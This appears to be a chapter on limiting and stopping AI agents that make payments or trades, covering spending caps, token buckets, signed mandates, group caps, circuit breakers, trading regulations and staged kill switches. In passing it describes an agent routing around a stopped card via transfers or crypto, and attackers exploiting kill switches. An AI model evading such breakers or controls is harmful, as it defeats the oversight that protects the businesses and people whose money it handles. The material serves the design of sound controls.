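A prefunded balance is the simplest of these limits. An agent with $2,000 in its wallet and no credit can't lose more than $2,000, even if an intruder raises its spending limit. Automatic top-ups undo this protection. If the wallet refills whenever it falls below $500, the agent can lose the balance repeatedly, so the top-ups need their own cap.

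A hard limit leaves the money in the main account and caps what the agent can take out. The online shop whose faulty agent refunded $1,000 a minute lost $20,000 before an employee stopped it. A cap of $5,000 a day would have stopped the refunds after five minutes without anyone intervening. But if the shop had to recall a product, honest customers would wait for their refunds until someone raised the cap. Davidovic and Tourpe describe a technical standard, ERC-6900, that lets a crypto wallet itself enforce spending limits, speed limits and restrictions on payees.

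A token bucket is a common way to limit how fast an agent makes payments. The agent has a stock of permits and uses one for each payment. The software adds r permits per hour until the stock reaches b. The agent can therefore make at most b + r·t payments in any period of t hours. With b = 20 and r = 12, it can pay 20 bills at once at the end of the month, but no more than 22 in any ten minutes. The same method can keep the number of cases sent to reviewers below what they can handle.

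If m is the largest payment allowed without approval, the most an agent can lose in t hours is

the smallest of: its balance, its hard limit, and m·(b + r·t)

An agent with a balance of $30,000, a daily limit of $20,000 and a maximum of $500 per payment could lose up to $11,000 in ten minutes. If nothing else stopped it, it would reach the daily limit after an hour and 40 minutes.

These controls have to run outside the language model. A stop command sent to the model as a message takes effect only after the model reads and follows it. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model. None of the seven designs with published code used code outside the model to enforce a limit on losses or holdings.

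### Signed mandates

A mandate is useful as a limit only if someone other than the agent can check it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches a digitally signed mandate to an agent's actions. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, the mandate specifies who is acting, under which conditions, and with what scope and limits.

The principal's device calculates the signature from the text of the mandate and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an agent, or an attacker controlling it, changes $200 to $2,000 in the mandate, the signature no longer matches the text and the payment fails. In the version Google published in September 2025, a shopper who is present signs the final basket, while one who won't be present signs conditions in advance, such as one pair of running shoes for up to $120 before Friday. A purchase at $150 would fail the check, but shoes in the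 wrong size at $119 would pass if the mandate didn't mention the size.

A signed mandate also doesn't track how much has been spent. If an agent shows the same $500 mandate to two shops at once, each sees a valid signature and a purchase within the limit, even if the two purchases together exceed it. The wallet or the card issuer has to keep the running total. Withdrawing a mandate is harder than signing one, because a shop that already has a copy may accept it until it expires, unless the shop checks a list of cancelled mandates. Making mandates expire after a day limits how long a shop could accept a cancelled one.

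### Why each agent's own limit is not enough

A chain of shops has 1,000 agents that order supplies. Each spends $50 a day on average but occasionally needs far more, so the chain caps each agent at $500 a day. One night an update makes them all order goods that nobody wants. Each agent spends its full $500 without exceeding the cap, and the chain loses $500,000.

The chain can prevent this with a group cap, a limit on what all the agents spend together. A group cap can be set much closer to average spending than the individual caps can, because the total varies proportionally less than any one agent's spending. If each agent's daily spending has a standard deviation of $100 and the shops' needs are unrelated, the total averages $50,000 with a standard deviation of about $3,200 (100 × √1,000). A group cap of $65,000 would almost never block a purchase the chain wanted, and it would reduce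 the worst daily loss from $500,000 to $65,000.

In practice, the shops all get busy before a holiday, so their agents' spending tends to rise together. If the correlation between any two agents' spending is 0.05, the standard deviation of the total rises to about $22,600, and a cap of $65,000 would block purchases on about one day in four. The cap would have to be about $157,000 to block purchases as rarely as before, which is still less than a third of $500,000. A cap that rises before holidays could be lower on other days.

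The individual limits are still necessary because without them one faulty agent could use up the group cap and leave the other 999 unable to order. Even with them, an attacker who controlled 130 agents could spend $65,000 and block the rest. The software must also reserve each amount against the group cap before it releases the payment. Otherwise 1,000 agents could check the total in the same second, all find room under the cap, and all pay.

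When agents work for different principals, it is less clear who should set the cap. If 300 firms rent the same agent, as in the earlier example of the faulty update, each firm sees only its own payments. Only the agent's provider, or a bank or card network that handles many of the payments, could notice a jump in the total.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

The best example of a working circuit breaker comes from the market for E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. American share and futures prices fell by more than 5 percent within a few minutes that day and then recovered almost as fast. Conventional trading software was heavily involved, but AI agents were not.

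Many traders protect themselves with stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell when the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, had software that looked for such chains. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, described how it worked in their report on the crash, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The software paused trading if the waiting stop-loss orders would have moved the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six points in either direction. At 2:45:28 p.m. it paused trading for five seconds.

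Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause (CME Group 2010). The market reopened at 1056.75 points and climbed to 1097 within three minutes, according to CME's Senate testimony (Duffy 2010). The regulators' final report, quoted in Drum (2010), found that selling pressure had partly eased during the pause and buying interest had increased.

One recovery after a pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it, and CME had an interest in the success of its own software. Prices might have recovered anyway, but not because the selling had ended. One trader, whose sales averaged 9 percent of the volume while it was active, kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., well into the recovery.

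The pause covered only futures, and many individual shares continued to collapse. About 14 percent of securities fell at least 10 percent below their 2:40 p.m. price, and some traded at one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had its own way to slow trading in a falling share, but orders could go to other exchanges that kept trading normally. The CFTC and SEC recorded disagreement over whether this slowdown attracted buyers or drove orders to trading venues with even fewer buyers. Regulators and exchanges then introduced pauses for individual shares that applied across all American markets, according to the final report as reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010).

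An agent could get around a pause in a similar way. If a breaker stops its card payments, the agent may try an instant transfer or a crypto wallet instead, which makes the money harder to recover. A breaker for agents therefore has to cover every payment method they can use.

A five-second pause gives trading software time to adjust, but it is too short for a person to read an order. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well in the market that day but might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A market pause works by giving buyers time to arrive, but waiting five seconds would not correct the importer's exchange-rate table. A breaker on payments should therefore stay in force until a person or software has found the fault.

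Newer market pauses can also miss a crash caused by AI agents. When Wang and Saxena showed simulated trading agents a fake headline, the pause that American exchanges now apply to large stocks didn't start in any of 300 runs. Under the real rule, a share's price generally has to stay at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds before trading pauses, so a very short crash can end before the pause starts. Freezing the agents' orders without input from the model did remove the crash, and so did hard loss limits outside the model. Both controls also worked in a test with no fake headline, where 400 agents selling into a falling market had deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

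These results come from a simulation, and a loss limit's effect depends largely on what happens when an agent reaches it. A limit that blocks further orders calms the market, but one that makes the agent sell can destabilize it, as in Kohli's simulation, where agents with the same risk rule all sold together.

### American and European rules for automated trading

Some of these controls are already compulsory for brokers. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), or Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to a securities market, including those that pass this access on to customers. They must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that look erroneous or exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and must also have "direct and exclusive" control over them. The thresholds apply "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker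 or dealer", which makes them a precedent for group caps. Knight Capital paid its penalty under this rule.

The rule applies to orders placed through such a broker, whether a person or an AI agent produced them. But its thresholds mainly limit the broker's exposure, so an agent could lose a customer's entire $50,000 without exceeding them, even if the rule works as intended.

A required limit can also be badly set. In its guidance *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reports finding unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks and unreasonable daily limits for customers. It also found firms that relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. FINRA wants firms to make sure that temporary increases in limits are reversed. A shop that raises its refund cap for a product recall and forgets to lower it loses the protection of the lower cap without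 noticing.

Futures exchanges also set their own limits. The CFTC reports that CME and ICE automatically reject orders that are too large or priced outside a reasonable range.

In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Firms also need automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages they send. After a strategy has repeated a preset number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement, and trading by an AI agent fits this definition. The kill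 function doesn't have to be automatic, so an employee may still have to decide to cancel the orders.

Both sets of rules leave large gaps for AI agents. They put duties on brokers and investment firms, not on a private person who runs an agent. They also cover only trading in securities and similar instruments, so they don't apply to an agent that pays invoices, or to much of the trading in crypto-assets. Davidovic and Tourpe doubt that safeguards from algorithmic trading will carry over easily to payments. Those safeguards work in trading because regulated intermediaries have central control and clear responsibility, whereas a payment agent may operate across several platforms on delegated authority.

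Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72 percent of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions among trading agents.

### When nobody answers

Software that holds a payment for approval needs a rule for when nobody responds in time. It can refuse the payment, which prevents losses from mistaken payments but also blocks correct ones that are urgent, or it can send the payment, which lets both through.

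Let x again be the amount, p the chance that the payment is wrong and r the share the firm would recover. Let D be the cost of missing the deadline if the payment is right. Sending the payment costs p·x·(1 − r) on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)·D. Refusing is therefore better if

p > D / (D + x·(1 − r))

Suppose a firm's agent submits two payments for approval at 2:30 p.m. and nobody answers. One is a $200,000 margin payment due at 3 p.m. Margin is the collateral a broker demands when a customer's investments lose value, and if it is late, the broker may sell the investments at a bad price. The other is a first payment of $20,000 to a new supplier. The estimates below are invented.

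| | Margin payment | New supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount (x) | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of being wrong (p) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Share recovered (r) | 95%, from a known broker | 20% |
| Cost of missing the deadline (D) | $15,000 | $50 |
| Average cost of sending | $20 | $320 |
| Average cost of refusing | $14,970 | $49 |
| Refusing is better if p exceeds | 60% | 0.3% |

The software should send the larger payment and refuse the smaller one. A single default for all payments would get one of them wrong, and so would a rule that refused everything above a certain amount.

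But a thief who learned that the firm sends margin payments when nobody answers the approval request would send a forged demand at a time when nobody was likely to respond. If the firm could recover none of the money sent to a thief, refusing would be better if the chance of fraud exceeded 7 percent. The firm should therefore send the payment by default only to the broker's usual account, and only if the amount matches a figure the software obtained directly from the broker.

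The 30 minutes also leave time to try more than one person. The software could alert the usual reviewer at once, phone a second reviewer after ten minutes and a manager after 20, and apply the default after 25, leaving the bank five minutes to process the payment.

Better still, the finance manager could sign a mandate in advance for margin payments to that account up to $250,000, so that a person has approved the payment rather than just not objected to it. Or the firm could keep an extra $200,000 with the broker. At 5 percent interest this would cost $10,000 a year, so it makes sense only if the firm would otherwise miss more than about two margin payments every three years.

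### AllPath and its circuit breaker

Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a trading agent that ran under both human approval and automatic controls. The agent followed live market prices but traded with pretend money in its main account. A second account mirrored the operator's real investments and could not place orders. Fixed code checked prices against written strategies and enforced limits on orders. Each night, a language model reviewed the day and proposed changes to the strategies, such as a new selling price.

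From 11 to 27 August 2026, the operator had to approve every change that came out of the nightly review. The agent proposed six changes, and the operator approved four and rejected two. All six had passed the automatic checks. In both rejected changes, the agent proposed buying closer to the market price after prices had risen beyond what it had planned to pay. The operator thought the rise in semiconductor shares was temporary and preferred to wait. The decisions took between 11 minutes and 80.7 hours, with a median of 8.8 hours.

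For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the same checks.

| | Approval period | Automatic period | Changes proposed in chat, automatic period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals | 6 | 56 | 57 |
| Took effect | 4 | 56 | 53 |
| Rejected by the operator | 2 | No approval needed | 1 |
| Replaced by a newer proposal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Typical delay | 8.8 hours (median) | Under about two minutes | Not reported |

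The automatic checks didn't reject any of the 56 changes. They tested whether a change was valid, for instance whether it was based on the current version of the strategy, but not whether it was a good idea. The agent added 19 rules in these weeks, and the operator later removed 11 of them, typically after eight days. Zhang doesn't treat every removal as proof of a mistake, but a bad rule could have affected trades for a week before the operator removed it.

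A circuit breaker was in place during the automatic period. If the account had fallen more than a set percentage below its peak, new changes would again have needed the operator's approval until the operator reset the breaker. The breaker never tripped, so it is unknown how well it would have worked.

This breaker sends work to people just when markets are falling and they are likely to be busy. The main account made 32 automatic changes in five weeks, which one person could easily have reviewed. But if a firm ran 1,000 such agents and a market fall tripped all their breakers, about 1,300 changes would need approval each working day. The importer's five reviewers, who together handle 75 cases an hour, would need about 17 hours to review one day's changes.

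A backlog of strategy changes awaiting approval does limited harm, because the old rules stay in force. But a circuit breaker that sent every payment to a person after a loss would create the queue that automatic controls are meant to avoid. It would be better to tighten the limits first, so that only payments worth a person's time reach the reviewers.

AllPath sensibly lets the agent close an option position even when the order exceeds the hard limits on order value. Closing a position reduces risk, and Zhang considers a control that traps the operator in a position to be dangerous itself.

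The study covers one system and 119 proposed changes, and the operator is also the study's first author. An operator with real money at stake might have been more careful, or more inclined to interfere. The two periods also came one after the other, in different markets, so comparing them can't show which form of control was safer.

### When a stop does harm

Stopping a trading agent can be a mistake, because cancelling its orders does not remove the risk of what it already owns and may block the trades that would reduce that risk. In one incident at AllPath, a program that the agent needed for closing option positions disappeared, and for two and a half hours it couldn't close one, although it had already sold the related shares. Nobody had pressed a kill switch, but doing so could have had the same result.

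An attacker can also trigger a stop deliberately. Someone who can't steal from the importer could send it a hundred fake invoices, fill the review queue until the breaker pauses its agents, and demand money to stop sending them. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that badly designed kill switches give attackers another target and can become a single point of failure. They also mention that one stop can set off others. If the importer's agents stop paying, its suppliers' balances fall unexpectedly, which may trip their own breakers. Banks rely on incoming money to make their own payments, so a stop at one bank could cut off cash far beyond it.

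Davidovic and Tourpe's answer is to distribute control over several points in the payment process and to respond in steps instead of shutting everything down at once. Each stop should affect as little as possible, and it should be clear who may use it and, afterwards, who did. They don't specify the steps, but for the importer they might look like this:

| Condition | Automatic response | Who can lift it |
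| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending at 1.5 times the usual level for that hour | Halve the speed limit | The software, once spending is normal |
| A sudden rise in held payments from one group of agents | Pause that group | A reviewer who has checked a sample |
| Spending at three times the usual level | Allow only wages, taxes and margin payments to known accounts | The finance manager |
| Signs of an intruder | Stop all agents and cancel pending payments | Two managers together |

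The importer can make the first step's alarm sensitive, because a false alarm there makes a few payments late and only the last step stops the payroll.

Sharing control between parties also has drawbacks. Suppose the importer and its bank each have a stop that fails in one emergency out of 100 and goes off by mistake once a year. If either stop can halt the agents alone, the agents keep running in only one emergency out of 10,000, but there are two mistaken stops a year. If both must agree, mistaken stops almost disappear, but the agents keep running in about two emergencies out of 100. These figures assume that the two stops fail for unrelated reasons, which is wrong if they rely on the same data. When a mistaken stop does little harm, either party should be able to halt the agents alone.

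Restarting needs limits too. If agents have been paused for 13 hours, they may all try to catch up in the first minute, which could trip the breaker again or send out a large sum before anyone knows whether the repair worked. The importer could release 20 payments, compare them with the invoices, and then raise the speed limit back to normal over the next few hours.
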